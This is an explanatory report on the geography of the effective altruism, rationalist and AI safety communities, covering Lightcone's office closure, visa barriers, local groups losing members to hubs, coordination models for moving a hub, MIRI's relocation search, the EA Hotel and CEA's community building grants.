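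Lightcone's offices cost about $1.4 million a year: about $70,000 a month for rent, $35,000 for food and drink and $5,000 for contractors, plus staff time worth perhaps $75,000 a year. If about 40 people worked there in a typical week, as two local community members had estimated in 2022, that was around $2,900 a month per person, or somewhat less if guests are counted. The rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be because Lightcone had paid extra for a flexible lease.

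The main reason for closing, more than cost, was that Habryka could no longer justify work that seemed to "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us". He had assumed that effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers were "roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems", so helping them work faster would be good for the world. He had doubted this for some time, and his doubts grew in late 2022 after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors.

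Habryka's objection accepts that hubs work. If an office makes people more productive, it makes harmful projects more productive too. Anyone who is more confident than he is that the work is good can accept this reasoning and still want to fund an office.

Some of the other complaints are harder for supporters of hubs to answer. Pace thought that few new projects had come from collaborations in the office, except between people who already had a long history together. He thought this was partly because people mostly socialised elsewhere. His account gives little support to the idea that chance meetings lead to new work. But he may have underestimated the office's benefits, because when he interviewed the leaders of three resident organisations and 13 other users, he learned of good effects he hadn't known about.

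Habryka also worried that the office had created an inner circle. He had felt anxious about being left out even though he was unusually well connected. He had given in to social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward, and called this "probably a terrible mistake". Pace regretted having let people in largely because they had major funding or were in good standing with the community. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was interested in the research or in getting ahead. When jobs and grants depend partly on who is inside, the choice of members also affects the people left out.

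Many AI safety researchers also told Habryka that they found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley and had better ideas after they left or spent less time with the core of the community, though he didn't know whether their work had improved. But the AI safety worker in Serbia went to the Bay Area two or three times a year and felt that each visit cleared up months of being stuck. Both could be true, since a researcher may need other people's help to get past an obstacle and then need to be left alone to follow an unpopular idea.

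Lightcone's staff didn't conclude that shared spaces were a mistake. They went on to run Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley that mostly hosts programmes and events. It has about 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's team, whereas more than 100 people had more or less permanent access to the old offices. Lightcone also charges for most things now. The staff accept that this will put off some people who would have benefited, but they think guests who pay have less reason to flatter their hosts.

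## What is the case for spreading people out?

Many people want communities outside Berkeley mainly because its shared offices and fellowships only help those who can get there. They also worry that hubs weaken the local groups that send them newcomers, and that people who live close together come to think alike and reach too few outsiders. Some add that spreading out would protect the field from a regional disaster.

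### Who can't move to a hub?

*There should be more AI safety hubs* bases its case mainly on mid-career professionals. Many AI safety jobs require people to relocate or strongly favour those who will. A new graduate can often move, but a forty-year-old engineer in Denver may have a mortgage, a partner with a good job and two children in school. She may stay even if she thinks AI could kill everyone. The post argues that the field loses experienced staff this way, as well as founders who may have a good idea for an organisation but nobody nearby who takes it seriously.

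Fellowships meant to open up the hub still favour young people without dependants, because an engineer in Denver who can't move to Berkeley for good probably can't spend three months there either. Rent has a similar effect. One LessWrong commenter thought that settling in a place only young technologists can afford excludes everyone else as effectively as an explicit rule would.

There seem to be no published figures on how often location rules out AI safety applicants. Most of the field's job adverts have been for San Francisco and London, but that doesn't show how many good candidates live elsewhere. An employer could count the applicants who withdrew on learning they would have to move, but this would miss everyone who never applied. A better test would be to advertise the same job twice, once in Berkeley and once as remote, and compare the strongest applicants.

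How much an employer loses by excluding people who won't move also depends on the job. An employer with fifty strong applicants for a junior post can lose half of them and still hire someone excellent. But if only three people in the world could run a particular research team, and two of them won't leave Toronto, an employer that requires a move loses much more, because it has at most one candidate left.

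### How hard is it to get a visa?

Other people want to move but can't get permission. The usual American work visa for a foreign engineer or researcher is the H-1B, which an employer sponsors. It lasts three years and can be extended for three more, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). Congress caps most new H-1Bs at about 85,000 a year, which the government allocates by lottery. Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap.

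In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B visa, when the usual fee was $2,000 to $5,000. The order exempted renewals and people already in the country on student visas (The Korea Times, *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year*, 2026). So an employer would have had to pay $100,000 more to hire an engineer in Bengaluru than to hire an equally good one finishing a doctorate at Berkeley on a student visa.

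Courts have disagreed about whether the fee is legal. A federal court in Washington upheld it in December 2025, according to The National Law Review's *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court* (2026). A judge in Massachusetts ruled against it in June 2026, after 20 states sued. Trump extended the order for another year that September, but within two weeks a judge in California blocked the fee under both the original order and the extension, as Mint's *Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle* reports. The government appealed both rulings against the fee. Meanwhile, officials had approved some petitions without the payment, according to a law firm quoted in Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee* (2026).

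At the end of November 2026, the government couldn't collect the fee, but employers couldn't be sure this would last. *California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty* (Davies and Mochernak, 2026) reports that the Long Beach school district wouldn't recruit abroad while the fee was uncertain, because it couldn't absorb the cost. A small AI safety non-profit might well make the same decision, whereas a leading AI company could easily pay.

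The government has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265 for each petition that counts towards the cap, and it could take effect in March 2027. Unlike the 2025 order, the fee would cover people already in the United States, including foreign students moving into their first jobs, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). It might spare university laboratories and some safety non-profits because of the exemption from the cap. Another change gives better-paid applicants better odds in the lottery, which should help the AI companies and hurt smaller organisations that pay less.

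The White House claims that the 2025 order cut requests to process H-1Bs at consulates abroad by nearly 97 per cent. It gave this figure while defending the policy, and some employers probably hired people already in the country instead. Even so, the fee seems to have badly hurt applicants abroad.

Students and exchange visitors have fared better, because in November 2026 a judge struck down a rule that would have set fixed limits on their stays. They can generally remain as long as they meet their programmes' requirements, according to Hindustan Times' *US court scraps Trump rule setting fixed stays for foreign students* (2026).

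Britain created two main routes for skilled workers in 2020. The Skilled Worker visa requires a job with a licensed sponsor and a minimum salary, while the Global Talent visa lets recognised researchers come without a job offer. A well-published academic may therefore find it easier to move to London than to Berkeley, though a promising beginner with no publications may struggle to move to either.

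Visa restrictions are a reason to spread people across countries, but not across American cities. An office in Denver would help the engineer who has two children there, but not someone in Bengaluru who can't get an H-1B.

### Do hubs empty the groups that supply them?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger in New York, complained in *What is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture* (2017) that many of the community's best people were moving to Berkeley, "hollowing out and devastating their local communities". He thought they felt comfortable leaving because they saw the purpose of those local communities as sending people to Berkeley.

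The next year an organiser in Vancouver collected similar stories in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us*. Seattle had lost at least half a dozen members in less than two years, including organisers, and its reading group had stopped meeting regularly for over a year. In Melbourne a whole generation of rationalists had left at the same time, though the group survived. Mowshowitz added that when most of the New York group's leading members left, the group collapsed for years. It had recently lost two more important people and very nearly lost its only meeting space.

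Vancouver had kept more of its members, probably because Canadians find it hard to get permanent residence in the United States. Immigration barriers can protect local groups by making it harder for their members to move to a hub. But Vancouver's members came home from workshops in the Bay Area convinced that nothing in their own city could compare, and the group was demoralised for years. A commenter said that people in Berkeley got depressed after these workshops too, and that the Vancouver group had been comparing its ordinary meetups with an unusually intense weekend. The organiser largely accepted this.

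Mowshowitz also said he would have put more work into New York's group if he had known how to stop Berkeley from recruiting the people he attracted. If other organisers think the same way, the prospect of losing people can keep a group small even in years when nobody leaves.

Another New Yorker disagreed. He had started improving the weekly meetups after a workshop in March, and the group had since gained several new people and a second venue. He thought the work brought benefits by the following Tuesday, whatever happened in ten years. He also noted that people moved in both directions. His wife and several of his best friends had come to New York from the Bay Area.

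The Vancouver organiser worried mainly that Berkeley took people faster than local groups could replace them, which would eventually hurt Berkeley too. Suppose a group has six capable organisers and develops two more each year. If a hub hires three a year, it gets 18 people in six years, and then the group is gone. If it hires two a year, it gets 12 in six years, but the group survives and the hub has hired 20 by the tenth year. These numbers favour faster hiring, since a shrinking group would probably develop fewer new organisers each year.

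Whether the slower rate is better depends on how urgent the work is. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within five years may prefer 18 people soon to 20 people later. Mowshowitz asked whether reducing existential risk was so urgent that everything else should be sacrificed for it, or whether people could do that work and maintain their communities too. He leaned towards the second answer, because money wasn't short and nobody knew how much time was left.

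By 2022 the Vancouver organiser had changed his mind about much of his original post. In *Changes in Community Dynamics* he wrote that AI alignment had become more urgent and that the development of advanced AI was heavily concentrated in the Bay Area, so reorganising the community no longer seemed worth it. He was less sure of this than many others seemed to be. He also had the impression that there was less resentment of Berkeley, though he had stopped organising some years earlier. He still feared that the supply of new people could collapse if too many groups lost their organisers at once. He thought this had become more likely because effective altruism's major organisations increasingly hired successful local organisers.

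These accounts show that some groups suffered badly, but not how often hubs were the cause. They come from people who cared enough to complain, and nobody compared the groups that lost members to Berkeley with similar groups that didn't. Volunteer groups also fade when an organiser has a baby or takes a demanding job. Some of these losses would happen without any hub, since a remote job at an AI safety organisation can leave someone in Seattle with no time to run a reading group.

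### When is a departure a loss to the field?

An organiser in Edinburgh has argued that small groups undervalue the people who leave. Some members there felt that Oxford was "taking" their best people. The organiser had felt this too, but came to see it as tribal. Members who stay turn up every month and talk about what they are doing, while those who leave may do more good without the group hearing about it. The organiser suggested keeping in touch with former members and inviting them back to give talks.

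A group loses something whenever an active member leaves, but the field loses only if the departure reduces what the group achieves by more than the member achieves by moving. Suppose a group produces one new researcher every two years. If its organiser takes a research job in London and hands over to a capable deputy, the field gains a researcher and loses almost nothing. If the group instead closes for six years, the field still gains the organiser but may lose the three researchers the group would have produced.

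It loses all three only if they wouldn't have found the field some other way. One LessWrong commenter who had organised many meetups doubted that he had ever converted anyone, because the people who came were already rationalists. If most groups are like his, closing one mainly deprives its members of company. But some people get involved through a local group after the online community has put them off, and without that group they might not have got involved at all.

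Planning can prevent much of the damage done when people leave for hubs. An AI safety organiser in Brisbane, who knew of no AI safety organisations in Australia, tells members openly that some of them will leave for London or the Bay Area. The organiser has been considering handovers like those in university groups, which expect to lose their leaders at graduation. An organiser in Hungary thought it wrong to nudge people towards staying, but wanted employers to stop requiring people to move for jobs they could do remotely.

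A commenter in Philadelphia had argued that some ambitious people should refuse to move to a hub, so that people in other cities had someone to learn from. But he was losing confidence in this, because the few people working on interesting projects in Philadelphia didn't seem to do much for everyone else. An organiser who stays from a sense of duty may not help the group or the field.

### Do people in one place think alike?

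*There should be more AI safety hubs* also warns that too much concentration leads to groupthink and makes people less likely to pursue new ideas. It says that the British and Bay Area communities have different priorities, and that debate between them improves the work of both. This is plausible, but the post gives no evidence that the debate has improved anyone's research. These are also two of the largest hubs in the field, so the example supports having a few strong hubs more than many small groups.

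A second hub could add independent opinions. Suppose 100 researchers each estimate how dangerous a new AI system is, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5 because they talk to each other and read the same things. Averaging their estimates removes most of their individual mistakes but none of the shared ones. If n people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent opinions is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is about two for these researchers.

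Now suppose they live in two hubs of 50. The effective number roughly doubles to 3.9 if the two hubs' errors are unrelated, but rises only to 2.2 if errors in different hubs have a correlation of 0.4. These correlations are invented, but in general a second hub improves collective judgement only if people there think differently.

Small groups far from a hub may not think more independently. A group with five members and no researchers of its own is likely to get its opinions from the same forums and conferences as everyone else, and perhaps its money from the same funder. Vancouver's rationalists lived about 800 miles from Berkeley and still spent years judging themselves by its standards. Distance probably helps most when people also have local colleagues who know the subject and can disagree with them.

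### Would more places reach more people?

During the pandemic, a LessWrong commenter in New Orleans argued that most of the world wouldn't care much about Catholicism if all the Catholics lived in Rome. He advised rationalists to move back near where they grew up. He thought one person campaigning for a better voting system in Charleston, West Virginia, might achieve more than another employee at a Bay Area start-up, especially with family connections to the mayor or the school board. People in hubs also miss what people elsewhere know. For example, the best ideas about zoning might come from Texas.

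Someone replied that if every Catholic lived in a different town, Catholicism would disappear within a generation. He doubted that people would listen to a lone rationalist, and thought that isolated members were more likely to burn out. Another commenter claimed that the Amish and the Mormons, who live close together, were better than Catholics at increasing their numbers. But the Amish grow mostly by having large families, so their growth is weak evidence about how to persuade strangers.

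The argument about reach is stronger for politics than for technical research. The commenter in New Orleans compared a concentrated movement to a party that gets plenty of votes but keeps losing the Senate because its voters all live in two coastal states. Rationalists are far too few to swing many elections wherever they live, but a senator from Ohio has more reason to meet three well-informed people from Ohio than three from Berkeley. A researcher trying to understand how a language model works gains much less from living in Ohio.

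### Can a movement spread too quickly?

People who want effective altruism to reach more countries disagree about how fast it should expand. *Neglected EA Regions*, a post on the EA Forum, proposed Facebook groups for parts of the world with few effective altruists, so that interested people could find each other and eventually set up national groups. A commenter from Christchurch, New Zealand, had benefited from something similar. A support network for local groups had created a Facebook page for the city in 2014 or 2015, and the commenter met a couple of other interested people through it. They had run a small but thriving group ever since.

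One critic thought such pages could easily do harm. He saw entering a new country as a research problem at first, because founders have to work out which problems matter most there and how to explain the ideas in a different culture. He thought they needed a deep understanding of effective altruism and strong links to its core. Even small obstacles, such as having to search for other people from the same country, could be useful in his view because they filter out founders who aren't ready. Another commenter had the impression that the movement was deliberately expanding slowly, in the belief that it had to get things right the first time.

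Another commenter thought an influential post against rushing to translate effective altruism into other languages was often wrong and amounted to "some very strong prior on inaction". The proposal's author added that waiting has risks too, because anyone can start a group and call it effective altruism. A group with no connection to the wider movement might become the default in its country before anyone better prepared arrives.

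The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of project. A Facebook page that introduces three people in Christchurch takes little effort to set up, and if it fails, hardly anyone will notice. A national organisation that translates the main texts and talks to newspapers can set people's impression of the movement for years, so its founders have much more reason to wait until they are ready. The critic's demand for strong links to the core also has a drawback, because founders who have spent years absorbing the views of Oxford or Berkeley may be less likely to bring new ones.

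## Can a community move its hub on purpose?

Some critics of Berkeley wanted everyone to move together to a new hub somewhere cheaper or more pleasant. A hub can last a long time in a city that few of its members would choose, because what each person gains by leaving depends on how many others leave too.

### Why does nobody leave first?

Suppose 300 people live in a hub, and each values having another member nearby at $100 a year. Each has 299 peers, so living there is worth $29,900 a year to each of them. In another city, rent is $15,000 a year lower. If all 300 moved, they would keep the same peers and each save $15,000 a year. But someone who moves alone gives up $29,900 to save $15,000, so nobody moves.

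The table adds up what each person gets from peers and cheaper rent as more people move.

| People who have moved | Each mover gets | Each stayer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $29,900 |
| 1 | $15,000 | $29,800 |
| 75 | $22,400 | $22,400 |
| 100 | $24,900 | $19,900 |
| 150 | $29,900 | $14,900 |
| 200 | $34,900 | $9,900 |
| 300 | $44,900 | – |

Once 75 people have gone, the next person does better by following them, so the rest of the move should happen without any more persuasion. But the movers are better off than they were at the start only when more than 150 have gone, and between 75 and 150 everyone is worse off. If the move stalled at 100, each mover would have lost $5,000 a year and each person who stayed would have lost $10,000.

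The numbers are invented, though the rent is realistic. Two AI safety researchers in Reno, Nevada, advertised a room in their house for $400 a month in the comments under *The rationalist community's location problem*. That was about $15,000 a year less than a room near Berkeley's shared offices cost in 2022. They hoped to attract more researchers and eventually fill a second house. In September 2021 the room was still empty, though they said they hadn't been trying very hard to fill it.

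The example assumes that the 200th peer is worth as much as the second. This is probably wrong for friendship, since nobody has 299 close friends. Suppose instead that the first 100 peers are worth $300 a year each and any others are worth nothing. Living in the hub is still worth $30,000 a year, but now 52 people could leave together and be better off, and the 248 who stayed would lose nothing.

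Jobs may work the other way, because if a place needs 200 people to support several employers, the first 52 to leave would lose that benefit completely. A group of friends may therefore find it much easier to leave than a network of organisations. The example also ignores the cost of moving and assumes everyone has the same tastes.

### Could people promise to move together?

The pandemic made leaving much easier. mingyuan pointed out that work and school were remote, people could end expensive leases, and nobody could see their friends anyway. In the example, this means living near peers was worth very little for a while, so people could save the rent without losing much. Most of the group houses mingyuan knew had moved or dissolved. But mingyuan thought most of those who stayed did so because their friends were there and they hoped the others would come back. People could leave without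 coordinating, but they still had to agree on where to gather again.

mingyuan's list of requirements ruled out many places. Most of Berkeley's rationalists were American citizens, so moving abroad would mean hundreds of visas. Many American towns ban unrelated adults from sharing a home, which would make most group houses illegal. The new place also had to be walkable, because people who need a car to see each other will meet less often. Some rationalists had driven out to look at Moraga, a quiet suburb near Berkeley, and found houses about five times as far apart as in Berkeley, with no pavements and no obvious place to meet.

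One commenter suggested an assurance contract, in which each person promises to move only if enough others do the same, so nobody risks moving alone. The model was the Free State Project, in which 20,000 libertarians signed a pledge to move to the same American state. Participants chose New Hampshire by vote. The commenter proposed consulting MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Centre for Effective Altruism first, then voting on a city and asking people to sign, with a target of perhaps 50.

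A target of 50 would be too low in the linear example. Each mover would get $19,900 a year, $10,000 less than before, and anyone who went back to Berkeley would do better. A target above 150 would leave the signatories better off even if nobody followed them. But if only the first 100 peers matter, 50 is almost enough. So the right target depends on how much people value a large community, and nobody had measured that.

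A contract also works only if people keep their promises. Signing up takes a minute, but moving may mean selling a house or persuading a partner to change jobs. The commenter who suggested the contract found the idea very interesting but was probably too tied to a group house to take part.

It doesn't help people agree on a city, either. One participant thought a coordinated move was basically impossible because people needed incompatible things from a city. They were more hopeful about moves that made sense even if nobody else came, such as buying a house in a small town within commuting distance of Berkeley. If others liked the town, they could buy nearby later. This avoids the risk of going first, but mostly because the buyer stays close enough to keep using the old hub.

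Another suggestion was to coordinate only the people who were leaving anyway. If nine people split evenly among Boston, Toronto and New Hampshire, none of them has much of a community, but if they all know that Boston is the usual second choice, all nine end up there. This requires much less of people than moving the whole hub, and it doesn't draw anyone else away from Berkeley. However, New York had long been a second hub and had still lost many of its leading members to Berkeley. One person suspected that the community had never had enough people, or enough commitment, for several hubs.

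### Why did MIRI decide to stay?

An employer can move more easily than a group of friends because it can take its staff's jobs with it. In 2020 MIRI was very seriously considering moving, either to another country, most likely Canada, or elsewhere in the United States, according to an employee who commented on mingyuan's post. The employee warned people not to assume MIRI would stay in the Bay Area when choosing where to live.

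mingyuan thought MIRI was paying too little attention to whether anyone else would come. In *Location Discussion Takeaways*, mingyuan describes going through all the rationalists they knew with some housemates, to see who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. They could think of five. mingyuan wanted any new location to be a college town or near a big city, where newcomers could find jobs and partners outside the community. The Boston area was mingyuan's choice if the community had to leave California, and Oxford if it had to leave the United States.

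MIRI's plans were changing at the same time. In December, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about, and said they were looking for more promising paths. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, up from an estimate of $6.8 million, mostly because it had relocated staff and taken precautions during the pandemic.

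Bensinger (2021), in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*, announced in May that MIRI would move "with high probability" and might choose a place within six weeks. MIRI mainly wanted a place where researchers could think unusually clearly. It was looking for a campus of at least 20 acres, ideally more than 50, that was quiet and close to nature but within reach of restaurants and a city. It also wanted low crime, stable taxes, permission to build and an easy journey to the Bay Area.

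Few properties met all these conditions. After hundreds of hours of searching, MIRI had identified about 30 promising areas, from Oregon and Montana to North Carolina and Vermont, but had found a campus it liked in only two of them. One was near Bellingham, a town of 90,000 people in Washington State, between Seattle and Vancouver. Homes there cost about 40 per cent as much per square foot as in Berkeley. The other was near Peekskill, a town of 24,000 on the Hudson River, 65 to 75 minutes by train from New York City. Bensinger said southern New Hampshire, Austin and Reno also appealed to MIRI, but it had not yet found a suitable property in any of them. He put the chance of moving to Bellingham, Peekskill or somewhere similar at about 50 per cent. Otherwise, he expected MIRI to give up on a campus and rent or buy ordinary offices in a city such as Reno.

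An employee of Open Philanthropy, speaking personally, felt "pretty bad" about both campuses because they were so far from major cities. The employee thought the distance could seriously hurt hiring, especially of people whose partners also needed jobs. Others objected that the train to New York took longer than it seemed. One person who had lived upstate said that an hour to Grand Central usually meant one and a half to two hours to their final destination, and sometimes more.

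The discussion also brought out information that MIRI might otherwise have missed. One person who expected to move with the group had severe seasonal depression and estimated about a 40 per cent chance of leaving within two years if they moved near Seattle. They had kept quiet because they thought they were the only one, and spoke up after another commenter described feeling drained by months without sunlight there.

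In June, MIRI decided to stay unless a new reason to move came up. Blake Borgeson, the board member who had led the search, said this was mainly because MIRI was less sure of its strategy after the December update. It didn't want to pay a large upfront cost for a campus based on a guess about what MIRI would be like in two or five years. It also planned to try putting less emphasis on working from Berkeley, and expected some staff to live elsewhere.

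The two favourites had also come to look worse. Bellingham seemed too isolated, and MIRI had grown more worried about the dark winters there. The area around Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country, and researchers who took long walks in the woods would have risked catching it.

MIRI was probably right to wait. According to *MIRI's 2024 End of Year Update*, MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to communications and governance research in 2023. A campus in the woods would have been a strange base for an organisation trying to inform policymakers and the public. One commenter warned in 2021 that a research institute in the woods suited one plan and would leave MIRI less flexible if circumstances changed.

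MIRI's reasons had little to do with whether the rest of the community would follow. It never tried to move the hub, so the episode doesn't show that a large employer couldn't have done so. MIRI's uncertainty also caused problems for other people. One commenter who had to choose where to live next asked for an answer "ideally this week". Another was 80 per cent sure of moving to Austin or the New York area fairly quickly if a hub started to form there. An assurance contract could have shown how many others were willing to move on the same condition.

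### Should new projects start somewhere else?

In 2022, people made two proposals on the EA Forum to change where effective altruism would grow next. In March, several writers compared 21 places or groups of places as possible hubs, from the Bay Area to Lagos. They wrote partly because so many effective altruists had just gone to the Bahamas, which suggested that people would move for a good enough reason.

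Their criteria included visas, language, laws on non-profits and companies, access to governments and the risk of war between great powers. They noted that the existing hubs often fell outside the top ten in international quality-of-life rankings, while the top cities tended to have few effective altruists. The coordination example predicts this, since people go where the others are even if they would be happier elsewhere.

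The list is useful for someone with a particular job to do. Brussels suits people who want to influence European Union policy, while Toronto combines strong AI research with an immigration system that favours skilled workers. The writers also warned that people in East Asia and Australia would struggle to schedule calls with colleagues in London and California. But they didn't recommend one city over the rest, and a longer list of good cities can make it harder for people to settle on one. The list includes Tübingen, a German university town where two of the writers lived. They acknowledged the connection, and one of them thought Tübingen might just be a worse version of Zurich for alignment research.

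The other proposal argued, with about 70 per cent confidence, that effective altruism in the United States should be centred on the East Coast, between Boston and Washington. It accepted that people and institutions already in the Bay Area might be best placed there, especially if they worked on AI safety, but said that anyone starting an organisation, programme or event should stop treating the Bay as the default.

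The author's main argument was that the East Coast has many more top universities, which matter because effective altruists recruit heavily from them. Boston and Baltimore are also good places to work on biological risks, Washington on policy and New York on animal welfare. Flying to London takes about eight hours from New York and eleven from San Francisco. The author also expected people to save money on rent and transport, and thought moving away from Silicon Valley would help the movement's reputation.

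Asking only new projects to go elsewhere avoids breaking up the existing community, but founders still have a reason to choose Berkeley. In the linear example, a newcomer to Berkeley gets 300 peers immediately. Even with no house to sell and no friends to leave, the newcomer would be better off in the cheaper city only if it had more than 150 members.

The East Coast already had more people than that, with 204 respondents from New York, Boston and Washington in the 2019 survey. But one commenter objected that these cities are too far apart to count as one hub, because any two people in a hub should be able to meet every week. That is easy between Oxford and London but not between Boston and Washington. Counted separately, each of the three cities was well behind the Bay Area. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because the author counted universities and specialities across the whole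 region, and no single resident could easily use them all.

The same commenter pointed out that founders who chose the East Coast would give up living near other organisations and especially funders. A large funder or employer might have to move first, and the move could take weeks or months of its entire staff's time. Someone who thinks AI is by far the most important problem may also see no reason to change the default.

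Other readers criticized the argument about universities. They said that people who recruit students can live near Harvard or Yale without everyone else moving there, since graduates usually leave anyway, and that replacing Silicon Valley with a cluster of famous universities might make the movement look more elitist. But a commenter from Israel noted that only one of the top 20 universities in a research-based ranking for AI was in the Bay Area, while five were on the East Coast. This weakens the case for basing academic AI researchers in the Bay Area, but not the case for basing people there if they need to work with OpenAI or Anthropic.

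The East Coast could also acquire some of Berkeley's faults. The commenter who criticised the distances liked Boston's relaxed social life, where it mattered less who had access to the best offices. But they suspected this was because Boston was a smaller hub, and expected the same hierarchy to appear if it became as popular as Berkeley.

### What became of the hotel in Blackpool?

A funder can also start a hub by paying the first people to come. In the linear example, the first mover would need $14,900 to make up for a year's loss, the second $14,700 and the 76th nothing. Paying each of the first 75 for one year would cost about $560,000. If everyone else then followed, the community would save $4.5 million a year in rent. This assumes that people move as soon as they would benefit financially, and that they all like the new city equally.

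The EA Hotel tried something similar on a small scale. It opened in 2018 in Blackpool, a seaside town in north-west England, and gave effective altruists free or subsidised rooms and meals while they studied or worked on projects. Its managers wanted people who were new to the movement and had few other opportunities. They estimated that they could support six to ten such people for the cost of one established effective altruist worker.

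The hotel almost certainly explains why Blackpool ranked eleventh for highly engaged respondents in the 2019 survey. A free room made the trip worthwhile even for someone who knew nobody there, so no one had to persuade hundreds of others to come.

The charity that runs the hotel, now called the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR), has put the cost of hosting someone at less than £1,100 a month, including food, cleaning, bills and a modest stipend. That is roughly $1,400, or about half of what Lightcone spent per regular user on its Berkeley office, which didn't provide housing.

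Even at that price, the hotel nearly ran out of money. *CEEALAR 2024 update* reports that it had enough to run for four months in November 2023, and for about a year and a half by the time of the update. The hotel had also turned towards AI safety. In *AI Winter Season at EA Hotel*, its managers announced a season for up to 30 people working on technical research, policy and outreach, which they hoped would provide "a critical mass of concentrated activity".

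The hotel was still open to applicants in 2026. CEEALAR had started grouping residents into cohorts so they could work together more easily. *Grantee Residency*, an advert whose terms match the hotel's, offers a place among 15 to 20 residents for up to £900 a month, or free for those who can't pay. The first stay is six weeks, and residents can extend it to a year.

The hotel has survived, but it doesn't seem to have turned Blackpool into a hub. Its managers were still trying to create a critical mass six years after it opened, and residents can live there for at most a year. A town can't build a permanent community this way unless some residents settle in the town afterwards. Austin Chen of Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, liked the hotel enough to make a small donation, but complained that it was too far for people in the Bay Area to visit. He invited anyone who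 wanted to start something similar in California to apply for funding.

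## How did the Centre for Effective Altruism choose which places to fund?

The Centre for Effective Altruism has mostly paid organisers in places that already had a community, whereas the EA Hotel paid people to come to a town without one. The Centre launched its programme, Community Building Grants, in February 2018 with grants of $5,000 to $100,000. The default for a full-time organiser was $35,000 for a year's living costs, plus $10,000 for the group's expenses.

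The Centre for Effective Altruism explained its reasoning in *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018). Staff thought a few large, established groups achieved far more than the average local group, so they wanted to strengthen the most promising groups instead of giving a little help to many. They had decided against similar plans before because effective altruism was so small that many groups struggled to reach critical mass, and because anyone good enough to run a group full-time might do more good in another job. They also worried that paying the first organiser who came along could keep out a better one later, since people rarely start another group in a city that already has a stable one.

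By 2018 the movement had more members and more money, and some local groups had impressed the Centre's staff. The staff decided to go ahead with the funding, but told groups to treat it as an experiment.

### Who got the money before 2021?

At first the Centre based its choices more on the applicants than on where they were. Interviewers scored applicants' general ability, their understanding of effective altruism and community building, and their group's potential, weighting the three equally. According to an October update from the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018), the programme made 22 offers in its first year, worth $623,000 in total. Eighteen of them paid people to work on their groups. The total was much higher than planned because the applicants were better than expected and staff had come to think that harmful side effects were less likely.

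Location wasn't one of the three criteria, but by one critic's count, about 90 per cent of the staff time the programme had paid for by late 2019 went to European groups. Geneva had received more than all the groups outside Europe combined.

Most of this imbalance seems to have come from who applied. The Centre accepted about 80 per cent of applications from the United Kingdom and from the United States outside the Bay Area, 60 per cent from the rest of Europe and 50 per cent from the Bay Area. But many more Europeans applied. A team in Oxford ran the programme and had announced it in only two places online. Europe also had more national groups, which often had plans ready and asked for larger sums. The programme's lead had already spoken to about half of the applicants. He accepted 70 per cent of them and 50 per cent of the others, though people who had talked to him may also have had a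 better idea of whether to apply.

In December 2018 the Centre gave Sarah Spikes $14,000 towards the rent of REACH, a community space she managed in Berkeley. But as far as she knew, the Centre paid nobody to organise the Bay Area's community. She found this odd, because better coordination should have been especially valuable where so many effective altruists lived. Someone replied that people in the Bay Area could contact MIRI or the Center for Human-Compatible AI themselves, and that the Centre already ran a conference in San Francisco. In other cities an organiser might have to set up a reading group or a conference. If that is right, an organiser in a hub can help more people, but each of them needs less help.

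The Centre judged its grants mainly by what happened to members' careers. In the first year it counted members who reached the interview stage for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas, and after that it planned to count those who went on to work in those areas. Staff recognised that this could tempt organisers to push people into jobs that didn't suit them. They later also considered how much the group had influenced each person, which matters because some members would have taken the same job anyway.

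In October 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism announced a higher bar for new grants. Harri Besceli, who ran the programme, thought the grants had varied a great deal in their impact, and he wanted to concentrate on the best. The programme had also raised slightly less money than expected. When a reader asked why he thought impact varied so much, Besceli said he had compared each group with the criteria but hadn't explicitly compared the groups with each other. The reader also asked which kinds of grant had the most impact, and Besceli said he would like to share what he had learned at some point but couldn't commit to a date. Grant-makers at a separate fund noted in EA Funds' *November 2019* (2019) that it was hard to tell what a community group had caused. The Centre stopped taking most new applications in August 2020 to improve its assessments.

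### The 16 key locations

In May 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism restricted its city and national grants to 16 key locations, which it believed had the largest numbers of highly engaged effective altruists. Staff used several sources, including the EA Survey and attendance at virtual events. Nine locations were countries: Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The other seven were cities: Berlin, Boston, London, New York, Oxford, Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area.

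The Centre also wanted to invest in places where effective altruism was small but had unusual room to grow. After a preliminary analysis, it felt confident about only one, India.

The Centre drew up a separate list of 17 universities, of which 13 were American, three were British and one was in Hong Kong. It picked them mainly because their graduates had often become very influential, as Nobel laureates, politicians or major philanthropists. A university could therefore make the list with hardly any effective altruists, whereas a city needed to have a large community already.

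Everyone else could apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which had not previously paid local organisers. The fund would decide for itself, usually after asking the Centre's opinion. Groups that already had a grant but weren't on the list could keep it until it ran out. The Centre also continued to give groups everywhere advice and money for things like events, books and websites.

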